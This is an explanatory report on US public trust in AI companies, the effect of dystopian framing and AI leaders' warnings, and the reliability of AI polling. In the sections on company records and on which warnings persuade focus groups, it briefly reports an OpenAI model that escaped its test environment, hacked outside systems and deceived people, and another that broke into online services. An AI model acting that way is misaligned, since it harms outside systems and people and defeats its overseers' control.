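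Fear for jobs fits the timing better. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in the same year that their trust in businesses fell by a third. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believe that they or someone they know lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios adds that research suggests the true share is smaller, but someone who wrongly blames AI for a friend's dismissal still feels he has just as much reason to distrust the people who built it.

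However, job fears can't easily explain why the rich trust AI companies more than the poor do. More educated people tend to earn more and worry more about AI taking jobs, yet Morning Consult found that adults earning over $100,000 trust AI companies to use AI responsibly by a margin of 11 points, while those earning under $50,000 distrust them by 22. People's expectations about who will profit from AI would explain this better, since the rich are more likely to own shares.

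Low trust in other institutions also plays a part. In Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), eight in ten Americans say businesses have raised prices more than necessary to increase their profits. People who think this of businesses in general are unlikely to make an exception for AI companies. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) finds that trust in federal government information has also declined since 2024 on a range of major issues. But general distrust doesn't explain why AI companies rank below most other industries. Pew also found that doubts about the government's ability to regulate AI grew between 2024 and 2026, while doubts about companies stayed at 59%. If a general loss of trust were causing both, they should have risen together.

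People's opinions of AI companies can change when they hear what the companies have done. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults in March and April. Most knew too little about particular AI companies to tell them apart. The interviewers then told them that Musk's chatbot Grok had produced and shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, many without consent, and more than 23,000 of children. The most common response was outrage and disgust, at 34%, and 13% said they hadn't heard about it. When the interviewers described Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, people in both parties praised the company.

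Such episodes have had little effect on national trust figures. Anthropic's trust score rose by only 1.4 points in the year to April 2026, which included its dispute with the military. Most people had no opinion of Anthropic and probably missed the story. OpenAI's score fell by 2.2 points, and xAI's fell by 5.5, the largest drop among ten leading brands.

No survey has measured all these causes together, so any ranking of them is a guess. General suspicion of business probably explains much of the low trust, and the belief that others will take the gains best explains why poorer Americans trust AI leaders less than richer Americans do. Some of Slingshot's respondents also thought Musk contradicted himself by warning about AI while building it.

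### Is the distrust warranted?

Outsiders can check whether a company has kept its promises when doing so became expensive, though they can't know what its executives are thinking. The record is mixed and varies by company.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit that meant to share its technology openly. The Washington Times (2026) writes that opinion of the company has soured partly because it later adopted a structure that let investors earn limited profits and tied it closely to Microsoft. Critics say it abandoned its mission of developing AI for humanity's benefit. OpenAI answers that it needed far more money than donations could provide and that its nonprofit remains in control. Musk, the most prominent critic, helped found OpenAI but now owns a competitor, so he gains if people believe him. Still, OpenAI did change a feature it had originally offered as a reason to trust it.

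OpenAI's broken promise about safety research is harder to defend. In July 2023, the company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team ten months later, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

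In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google pledged not to design AI for weapons. It openly removed the pledge from its principles in February 2025. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to protect national security. Someone could find that argument convincing and still conclude that Google will drop a pledge whenever it changes its mind.

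Other decisions are to the companies' credit. Anthropic held to its limits on military use even though the Department of War blacklisted it and signed a deal with OpenAI instead. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it had "critical" abilities in computer hacking. TechSpot notes that this came soon after news that another OpenAI model had broken into several online services. The delay suggests that OpenAI will accept some commercial cost for safety, although the break-in suggests that its precautions had already failed once.

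These cases show that a company can usually release itself from a voluntary promise, and that it may do so for reasons its leaders sincerely believe. They are too few to show how often AI companies keep their word. OpenAI's charter, for example, promises that the company will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close enough to AGI, but OpenAI itself would largely judge when that had happened. It is therefore reasonable to want someone outside the companies to check what they do. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

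Few respondents can have based their distrust on this record, since fewer than half of voters had even heard of Anthropic in March. Their caution can still be sensible, just as a patient can reasonably want proof of a surgeon's qualifications before an operation without having evidence that he is incompetent. But the patient's caution isn't evidence about the surgeon, and a poll in which most young adults decline to trust Amodei is similarly weak evidence of how he would behave.

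## Do dystopian stories and warnings shape public attitudes?

AI leaders have said for years that their products could put millions of people out of work or even end humanity, and some commentators think this is why the public dislikes AI. In experiments, warnings change what people say about AI, usually by a modest amount, but the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards and didn't check whether the change lasted. The polls suggest AI leaders' warnings explain only part of the public's wariness.

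### How a frame could change someone's mind

*Framing* means emphasizing some aspects of a subject over others. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (2026), Scheufele gives the example of American conservatives who argue for the same policies by talking about "energy independence" instead of climate change. A *dystopian framing* of AI focuses mainly on loss of control, mass unemployment, oppression or extinction. Researchers also call this the "Pandora's box" frame, and contrast it with a "social progress" frame that presents technology as a source of solutions. *Does “distance lend enchantment”?* traces both frames to films and news.

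A frame can make a risk easier to think of. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Someone who has just read about a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot will probably overestimate how often this happens.

A frame can also change how much weight people give to things they already know. A nurse may know that AI can spot tumours and that her hospital might use it to cut staff. She learns nothing new from a headline about redundancies, but if a pollster rings that evening, she may think about her job rather than her patients when she answers.

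Both effects can happen in minutes. *Cultivation* is a slower process in which years of similar stories shape people's idea of what the world is like. The theory began with television in the 1970s. Its basic prediction is that the more people watch, the more their picture of society resembles the one on the screen, as *The Relationship Between Crime-Related Television Viewing and Perceptions of the Death Penalty* explains. *Optimus Primed* applies the idea to robots, which most people saw in films long before they saw any in a warehouse or a hospital.

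How much a story should change someone's mind depends on who is telling it. A screenwriter can depict a machine revolt without claiming that one will happen. Journalists expect to be believed, but they pick events partly because they are unusual. Campaigners choose the stories that win support. AI leaders know things about their systems that outsiders don't, but they also have a financial interest in selling them.

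### Films and shared pictures of the future

For "Scary Robots" (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked 1,078 people in Britain how they felt about eight common visions of the future with AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, one of AI making life easier and one of AI making it longer, produced more excitement than concern. The other two hopeful visions worried people at least as much as they excited them, which suggests that happier stories from the industry may not be enough to win people over. The survey couldn't show whether films had caused the worry.

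*Sociotechnical imaginaries* are a society's shared pictures of the future that technology will bring. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009 in a comparison of nuclear policy in the United States and South Korea. They argued that the American state saw its job as containing a dangerous technology, while the South Korean state saw nuclear power as a way to develop the nation. Pew's finding that Americans are three times as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned about AI fits that history, but it would also fit several other explanations, and the concept is too broad for a survey to isolate.

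Films might have less influence than their fame suggests, because people know they are fiction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* gave people a way to imagine losing control of AI but also made it seem like something that only happens in blockbusters. They contrast these films with *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they credit with changing opinion. Its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

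Cultivation is hard to test because researchers can't randomly assign people to twenty years of science fiction, and people who already find machines frightening or fascinating may choose to watch more of it. Comparing audiences gives some indirect evidence. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that the media Americans follow predict their views of climate science much better than their views of AI science. News may have little influence on opinions of AI, or different outlets may tell similar stories about it and change their audiences' views in the same way, which a comparison between audiences would not detect.

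### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the best-known warning from AI leaders, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published it with hundreds of signatures, including those of leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

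Most Americans polled on the CAIS statement on AI agreed with it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports 70% agreement in a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters that July. Among those who disagreed in Rethink Priorities' survey, the most common reason (36%) was that other priorities, especially climate change, mattered more, which is compatible with thinking the risk is real.

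These polls don't show that the statement changed anyone's mind, because they didn't measure what the same people thought before reading it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The statement doesn't seem to have made many people curious, though people can worry about something without searching for it.

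### What experiments have found

Critics often say such warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made this complaint about stories of superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through the survey platform Prolific, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

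Participants read five headlines, each with the opening lines of its article. One group read only about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups.

Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one step and the rest not changing. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but that rise could be due to chance given how many comparisons the researchers made.

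The same headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as would be expected if the headlines were a distraction. But the third experiment, which was larger, found no such drop. Participants in that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe, regardless of what they had read.

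Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" draw attention away from present ones. The qualification matters because a reader can give both dangers the highest rating, while a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in the institutions that set agendas and fund research.

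Longer texts can affect broader opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After reading, they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed, and it was unclear whether they had become more afraid of losing control of AI.

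Hou and colleagues found extremely strong evidence that opinions of AI's effect on society had changed. The answers were about 147,000 times more probable if there had been a change than if there hadn't. This figure, called a *Bayes factor*, measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not how large the change was. The analysis had no control group, so some readers may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after, which could account for part of the result on that topic.

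Another 718 participants read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Some versions described the software in human terms, such as by saying it "thinks", and others did not. The wording made little or no difference to opinions. In a single sitting, an article's claims about AI seem to matter more than whether it makes AI sound human.

Kestin and Soares measured the effect of a live event. Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. Among 89 attendees, the average estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would kill or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterwards.

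About six in ten gave the same answer both times. The talk had the most effect on the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. People who go to a talk about human extinction are not typical of the public, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though they answered anonymously.

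### Which warnings persuade people

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

That ranking compares messages with one another, so the extinction messages could still have had an effect. A father might find a message about his daughter's safety more compelling than one about extinction and still be more worried after reading both. The themes' scores also depended on particular sentences. One message about an AI therapist scored so poorly that it lowered the score of the whole mental health theme.

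Real events may persuade people more than predictions do. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people reacted to scripts in favour of safety rules. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed test environment, hacked outside systems and deceived people. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

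Participants in the second round brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, partly because the new script acknowledged that the risk sounded like a Hollywood film. These stories seem to have helped them understand an event they already knew was real, much as Hiroshima made *The Day After* believable.

Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, and focus groups are too small and unrepresentative to measure how much of the public would react this way. The first round did suggest that people can support regulation without fearing catastrophe. Participants backed all six proposed policies, including a compulsory off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

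### Did AI leaders cause their own unpopularity?

Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* blames the backlash on what AI leaders have said. In 2015, Altman told a conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2023, he described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us". Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, thinks the industry had an attractive story about freeing people from drudgery and spoiled it with "fearmongering".

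The largest shift in American opinion coincided with warnings about AI, but the timing isn't enough to show that the warnings caused it. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year of the extinction statement. Millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time that year, and journalists wrote far more about AI of every kind.

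The likely size of the effect is another reason for doubt. In 2022, 38 of every 100 adults were mainly concerned, and in 2023, 52 were. If hearing AI leaders' warnings made an extra four in every 100 people mainly concerned, the warnings would explain four points of that 14-point rise if everyone heard them, and two if only half did. To explain all of it, they would need to be three and a half times as persuasive, reach everyone and not wear off. Years of repetition might achieve that, but each experiment tested only a single sitting.

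Public opinion after 2023 didn't follow the warnings closely either. AI leaders kept issuing them, yet Pew's national figure stayed flat, and the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell nine points between 2023 and 2025.

The claim that warnings shape public attitudes fits the data better for young adults and jobs. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The extinction statement came too early to explain that rise, but predictions of mass unemployment roughly coincided with it. In May 2025, for example, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Young adults had the most reason to feel threatened by that prediction. The share of them who expected AI to create jobs fell from 14% in 2025 to 5% in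 2026.

Even on jobs, AI leaders may have been describing a fear that people already had. In 2023, two years before Amodei's prediction, three-quarters of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the figure is now 79%. A graduate who has watched a chatbot do her coursework in seconds can work out for herself that an employer might use one too.

Comparisons between countries also count against the claim. Newspapers around the world reported the warnings, yet opinion of AI products improved in Germany and France between 2022 and 2025. American media may have given the warnings more coverage, so the comparison isn't decisive.

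Half of Americans did not know who Amodei was in April 2026, so many can't have been paying close attention to AI leaders. His predictions could still have reached them without his name attached. The warnings could also damage AI leaders' reputations without making anyone more afraid of AI. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense may still dislike an AI leader who says his product might kill everyone but keeps building it. Some of the people Slingshot Strategies interviewed made a similar complaint about Musk.

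Predictions of job loss have therefore probably added to young adults' worry, while the extinction warnings seem to have had little effect on the national figures. Asking the same people every few months what they had heard and what they thought would give better evidence. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in this research.

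### Honesty and marketing

Even if the warnings caused the backlash, that wouldn't mean AI leaders should have kept quiet. A drug company that believes its pill might cause heart attacks has to say so, even if that hurts sales. An executive who believes his product might cause a catastrophe has at least as strong a duty to warn people, since they will bear the risk whether or not they buy it.

Critics answer that a speculative danger doesn't deserve so much attention. In 2023, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 1% risk is reason enough to ground a plane that might crash, but not to call a plumber about a tap that might leak.

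This defence applies only if speakers believe their own warnings, and some people suspect that AI leaders don't. The Wire Science asks why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that publicising a hypothetical threat costs companies much less than dealing with the harm they are already causing. A warning that a product might take over the world can also advertise it, by implying that it is very powerful.

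*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. It offers a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made people worry more about extinction. The history of these warnings also makes a marketing motive less likely. Altman was predicting the end of the world months before he helped found OpenAI, though Capital Brief allows that he may have been joking, and many of the researchers who signed the 2023 statement had no AI product to sell.

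A warning can be sincere and still be good for business. It may also help a company with one audience and hurt it with another, so people can accuse AI leaders of both clever marketing and terrible public relations. An employer who hears that AI will soon do the work of half his junior staff may buy AI, while the junior staff may vote for whoever promises to stop it. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. Signing a one-sentence statement cost OpenAI nothing, but it lost some revenue when it slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities.

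### When a frame misleads

Every account of AI leaves something out, so selecting facts doesn't by itself make a frame misleading. A better test is whether the audience ends up with more accurate beliefs. A story can fail that test even if every sentence in it is true.

Trippenbach and colleagues come close to recommending this. They acknowledge that reports of a teenager's suicide can make people think such deaths are more common than they are, and suggest campaigners use stories like these "regardless of how common they may be". Parents need to know that a chatbot may have contributed to a death. But a campaign that repeats the story without saying how rare such cases are, or that nobody knows, gives parents a less accurate idea of the danger to their own child.

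The test is harder to apply when experts disagree about the facts. Kestin and Soares compare their Harvard audience with a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%. The audience started at about 50%, and the event moved it further from the researchers' estimate. Whether the talk misled or informed people depends on whether the researchers or Soares are right, and we can't tell that from the size of the change. The researchers also answered before three years of rapid progress, and they weren't asked to assume that development would go unimpeded.

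A speaker can still be honest about a disputed risk by saying how likely he thinks it is, what evidence he has and who disagrees. Amodei often does some of this in his essays, for example by admitting which of his forecasts are guesses. The 2023 statement, a single sentence, cites no evidence and doesn't mention who disagrees. It also gives no probability or date, so people who put the risk at one in a thousand could sign it alongside people who put it at one in two.

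Companies that promise cures and abundance may also shape public attitudes, since optimistic framing has done so in some experiments. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told some of 2,142 Americans about AI's environmental benefits and others about its environmental harms. Hearing about the benefits lowered support for regulating AI, and hearing about the harms raised it. In Germany, *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* found that presenting AI in terms of progress instead of risk increased trust in it.

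Larger promises about AI may be less persuasive. Engagious also played its focus groups a script about the benefits AI would bring. Participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy, and they rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

Companies have a stronger motive than most speakers to frame AI favourably, because optimism can bring them sales and lighter regulation. An advertisement that promises a cure for cancer can mislead, even if every word is true, by leaving out how capable the AI would have to be. A patient who knows only about the cure can't tell that it might depend on AI she would rather see held back.

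## How much weight can these polls bear?

Most of the evidence so far comes from polls, which can mislead. A sample may be unrepresentative, either by chance or because of how the pollster recruited people. A question may suggest an answer, or respondents may have had no opinion until they were asked. Some findings about AI hold up well despite these problems, while others depend almost entirely on how the pollster asked the question.

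### Sampling error

Suppose exactly half of Americans worry about AI. A pollster who picks 1,000 of them at random will rarely find exactly 500 who worry, just as 1,000 coin tosses rarely give exactly 500 heads. The *margin of error* is how far chance is likely to move a result. About 95 of every 100 such polls will fall within that margin of the true figure. For percentages near 50, the margin in percentage points is 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, or about 3.1 points for 1,000 people, so halving it takes four times as many people.

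For the 51,993 people in Anthropic's Public Record, the formula gives a margin of error of about 0.43 points, but Anthropic reports 0.6. Weighting explains the difference. YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states so that Anthropic could report on each one. The largest state sample was New York's, with 1,902 people, so Californians made up less than 4% of the total sample, although they are about 12% of the population. Each Californian's answer therefore counted about three times as much as the average answer, which also tripled the effect of chance in which Californians were sampled.

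Statisticians express this loss as an *effective sample size*. They add up everyone's weights, square the total and divide it by the sum of the squared weights. If 100 people have a weight of 1 and another 100 have a weight of 3, the effective sample size is 400² ÷ 1,000 = 160, so the 200 answers are only as precise as 160 unweighted ones. Anthropic's margin of 0.6 points implies an effective sample of about 26,700, roughly half the number of people who took part.

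The national estimates are still very precise, but the estimates for single states are much less so. Anthropic reports that worry about job loss ranged from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa. With about 1,000 respondents in each state, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about eight points between the highest and lowest states, even if people worried equally everywhere.

Not every pollster accounts for weighting in its margin of error. Bryson Gillette weighted its 2,000 respondents but reported the 2.2-point margin that the simple formula gives for an unweighted sample, so its true margin must be somewhat larger.

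A change between two polls has a bigger margin of error than either poll, because both could be off. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives a margin of 1.8 points for the June 2026 survey, in which 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. If the margin was about the same in 2025, the margin for the change is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. The two-point rise from 50% in 2025 is within that margin and could easily be due to chance, but the 15-point rise from 37% in 2021 is too large to be easily explained by chance.

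But Pew had also reworded the question. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn human tasks such as recognizing speech. The first survey with the current wording, in December 2022, found 38%, so the rise under the same wording is 14 points.

Results for age groups are less certain because they come from fewer people. If 500 of Pew's respondents each year were under 30, chance would be an unlikely explanation only for changes of more than about six points in that group, or somewhat more after weighting. Young adults' concern rose from 47% to 55% in the past year, which is only just above that threshold. It has risen 16 points since 2024, which is well above it, and Gallup found a similar rise with a different question.

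### Who answers and who pays

A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't make the sample representative. A 70-year-old who fills in online surveys for reward points is probably more comfortable with technology than most people her age. If a pollster weights an opt-in panel by age, her answers also stand in for those of 70-year-olds who avoid computers. Anthropic's reported margin of error of 0.6 points doesn't account for this bias, and its survey covered only internet users.

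Some people also click through opt-in surveys at random or lie to qualify for a reward. When Pew tested one such survey, 12% of the adults under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. This matters because many claims about young people's attitudes to AI come from online polls. The CNBC ratings of executives, for example, are weaker evidence about young adults than Pew's yearly question.

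Companies and campaign groups pay for much of this research, and both have an interest in the results. A sponsor can choose the questions and how to add up the answers, so it can get a helpful figure without falsifying anything. In the Public Record, Anthropic counted any answer above the lowest of five options as "worried", yet for 17 of the 20 harms, most people chose "not worried". Anthropic could have reported, just as accurately, that most Americans don't worry about AI-assisted surveillance or terrorism.

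Anthropic warns against comparing its figures for hopes and fears because respondents could choose only three of 17 hopes but any number of the 20 fears. The average hope could therefore get no more than 3/17, or about 18%, while every fear could have reached 100%. This makes the 48% who chose curing disease a much stronger result than it seems next to the 64% who worried about jobs. But the freedom to choose more fears doesn't fully explain the worry about jobs. Pew's 2024 survey used a stricter test, and 56% were highly concerned about job loss.

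### Agreeing with everything

People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, out of politeness or to finish sooner. In an American experiment from the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some people whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked others whether they agreed with the reverse. A majority of each group agreed.

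This *agree-disagree bias* probably inflates some findings about AI. In the Elon University survey, majorities agreed both that society should share AI's wealth widely and that workers must adapt without outside help, and some respondents may have agreed regardless of what the statements said. The AI Policy Institute found that 82% agreed companies should first show they can control AI smarter than humans, and that figure may be inflated for the same reason. Questions that make people choose between two statements avoid the problem.

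Bryson Gillette asked people whether they supported various approaches to advanced AI, one at a time. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until companies prove it safe. At least a third must have supported both, although one approach would let development continue and the other would stop it. Those respondents may only have wanted more caution than there is now.

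A few weeks later, Anthropic asked about slowing AI in a different way and got a much lower figure. Respondents chose the three measures they thought would best ensure AI benefits humanity, and 27% chose slowing development for safety. More chose making companies legally liable for harm (47%), putting safety before growth (44%) and independent watchdogs with real power (29%).

Each sponsor got the result that suited it. The Future of Life Institute could report that most people support a pause, and Anthropic could report that few people put slowing AI among their top three measures. Both results could be right, because Bryson Gillette's figure measures how many people would accept a pause, while Anthropic's measures how many make slowing AI a priority. Someone might support a proposed pause and still think that lawsuits would do more good. It would be misleading to quote either figure as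 the level of public demand for a pause.

### Lists that supply the answer

In July 2026, Pew directly tested how listing issues affects people's answers. It asked 3,554 adults which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. Half answered in their own words, and half chose from five listed issues or wrote in another. The percentages in the table come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026).

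| Issue | Own words | From a list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The economy | 27 | 47 |
| Healthcare | 4 | 19 |
| Immigration | 7 | 14 |
| Education | 1 | 5 |
| Technology or AI | 2 | Not on the list |
| Don't know or no answer | 27 | 2 |

The share of people who chose healthcare was nearly five times as large when Pew included it in a list of five issues. More than a quarter of those who had to think of an issue themselves gave no answer, while almost everyone who saw the list picked one. Some may have disliked typing, but many probably had no particular issue in mind without the list.

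The rankings of hopes and fears about AI all come from lists like this. They show how people compare the listed items, so a hope that Anthropic left off its list could not rank. Pew's list left out AI, which shows how a pollster's choice of items could keep concern about AI out of the results.

### Opinions about machines that don't exist

A *non-attitude* is an answer that someone makes up on the spot, without a settled view. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about the "Public Affairs Act", a law the researchers had invented. About a third gave an opinion.

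Superintelligence doesn't exist, and most people have had little reason to form a view about it, so Bryson Gillette gave respondents a long description first. They read that superhuman AI could outmanoeuvre human organizations and design better versions of itself, that many researchers think it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks" while supporters expect "enormous benefits". The description made the question clearer, but the results reflect the views of people who had just read about those risks and benefits. A description that left out the rapid self-improvement might have produced different answers.

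The least informed respondents showed some signs of non-attitudes, meaning answers that don't reflect a real opinion. People with the lowest scores on the firm's quiz about AI put an immediate pause among their three favourite approaches, yet they were also one of the groups most likely to support unrestricted development, at 39%. Different people within the group may have given those answers, or some may have agreed with every proposal.

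Someone who says superintelligence should wait for proof of safety is probably applying a general rule that she would also apply to a new drug or an aircraft, and she doesn't need a view about self-improving machines to hold it. That would explain why support for putting safety first is high whether the pollster describes superintelligence at length or asks about AI in general. Answering "never" takes a more definite view of the technology, so the 30% figure for that answer is less reliable than the 64% figure for people who wanted superintelligence never or only with proof of safety. A pollster could test how settled these views are by asking the same people again six months later and counting how many had changed their answers for no obvious reason.

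### Did AI matter in the midterms?

People can also have a firm opinion about something they rarely think about. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Estimates of AI's salience in 2026 ranged from almost no voters to more than half.

Gallup (2026) asks adults every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that AP-NORC's October survey let respondents call any number of issues important to their vote. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters after the November elections what had driven their choice. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) describes exit polls about the data centres that run AI.

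| Question | Answer | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most important problem, in own words (May) | Technology: under 1% | Gallup |
| One issue candidates should discuss, in own words (July) | Technology or AI: 2% | Pew Research Center |
| What drove your vote (November) | AI: 1%, the lowest of all the options | Mills |
| Issues most important to your vote, any number (October) | AI: 35%; the economy: 85% | EconoTimes |
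| How important data centre construction is to your vote (October) | Extremely important: 30% | EconoTimes |
| Whether data centres were a factor in your vote (November) | A major factor: over half | CBS News |

Few people name AI when they can pick only one issue, but it looks important when they can pick as many as they like. The single-issue figures are better evidence of what decides votes, because a voter has to weigh every issue at once. Pollsters on both sides agree that the cost of living came first. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026), a poll of 3,000 midterm voters for the progressive group Navigator, found that it was the strongest motive and that healthcare, corruption, immigration and the Iran war also played a part.

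AI may have tipped a few close races in the 2026 midterms, but there is little sign that it moved many votes from one party to the other. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win, and CBS did find that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats. But most voters overall backed Democrats, who won a very large majority, and many of the data centre opponents would have done so anyway. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, and they still voted mainly for Republicans.

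Opinion had a much clearer effect when people voted on data centres directly. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local measures. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. Places that hold such votes usually have an unpopular project nearby, so the results don't show how the whole country would vote.

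Votes on data centres do match the polls, however. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten adults told Gallup they opposed a local AI data centre, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Quinnipiac found 72% opposed. Dreksler and colleagues warn that attitudes don't translate directly into behaviour, so a poll result that also predicts votes is unusually strong evidence. But it is evidence about data centres, which people also oppose because of electricity bills and water use, so someone who votes against one may use a chatbot every day and have no objection to AGI.

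Because AI is a low priority for voters, politicians have some freedom to ignore public opinion on it. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party's policies on AI. People might still accept strict rules. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A party probably wouldn't lose many votes by regulating AI, or by doing nothing, at least until AI puts more people out of work.

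### Asking again after people have heard the evidence

A *deliberative poll* is meant to show what people would think if they knew more about an issue and had time to consider it. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, developed the method in the late 1980s. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, then reads briefing material that advocates on different sides have checked. They discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator, question experts, and answer the same questionnaire again.

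Opinions can change a great deal. In the late 1990s, Texas electricity companies held eight deliberative polls on where their power should come from. On average, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. All the participants were familiar with electricity bills, so opinions about superintelligence, a less familiar subject, might move at least as far.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used the method for a forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 people from the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain. Afterwards, majorities in all four countries thought AI's impact had been positive, and most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot. Meta makes chatbots and chose the subject, so this result also comes from a sponsor with a stake in it. The forum was about how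 chatbots should treat their users, and people who approve of humanlike chatbots may still not want a company to build superintelligence.

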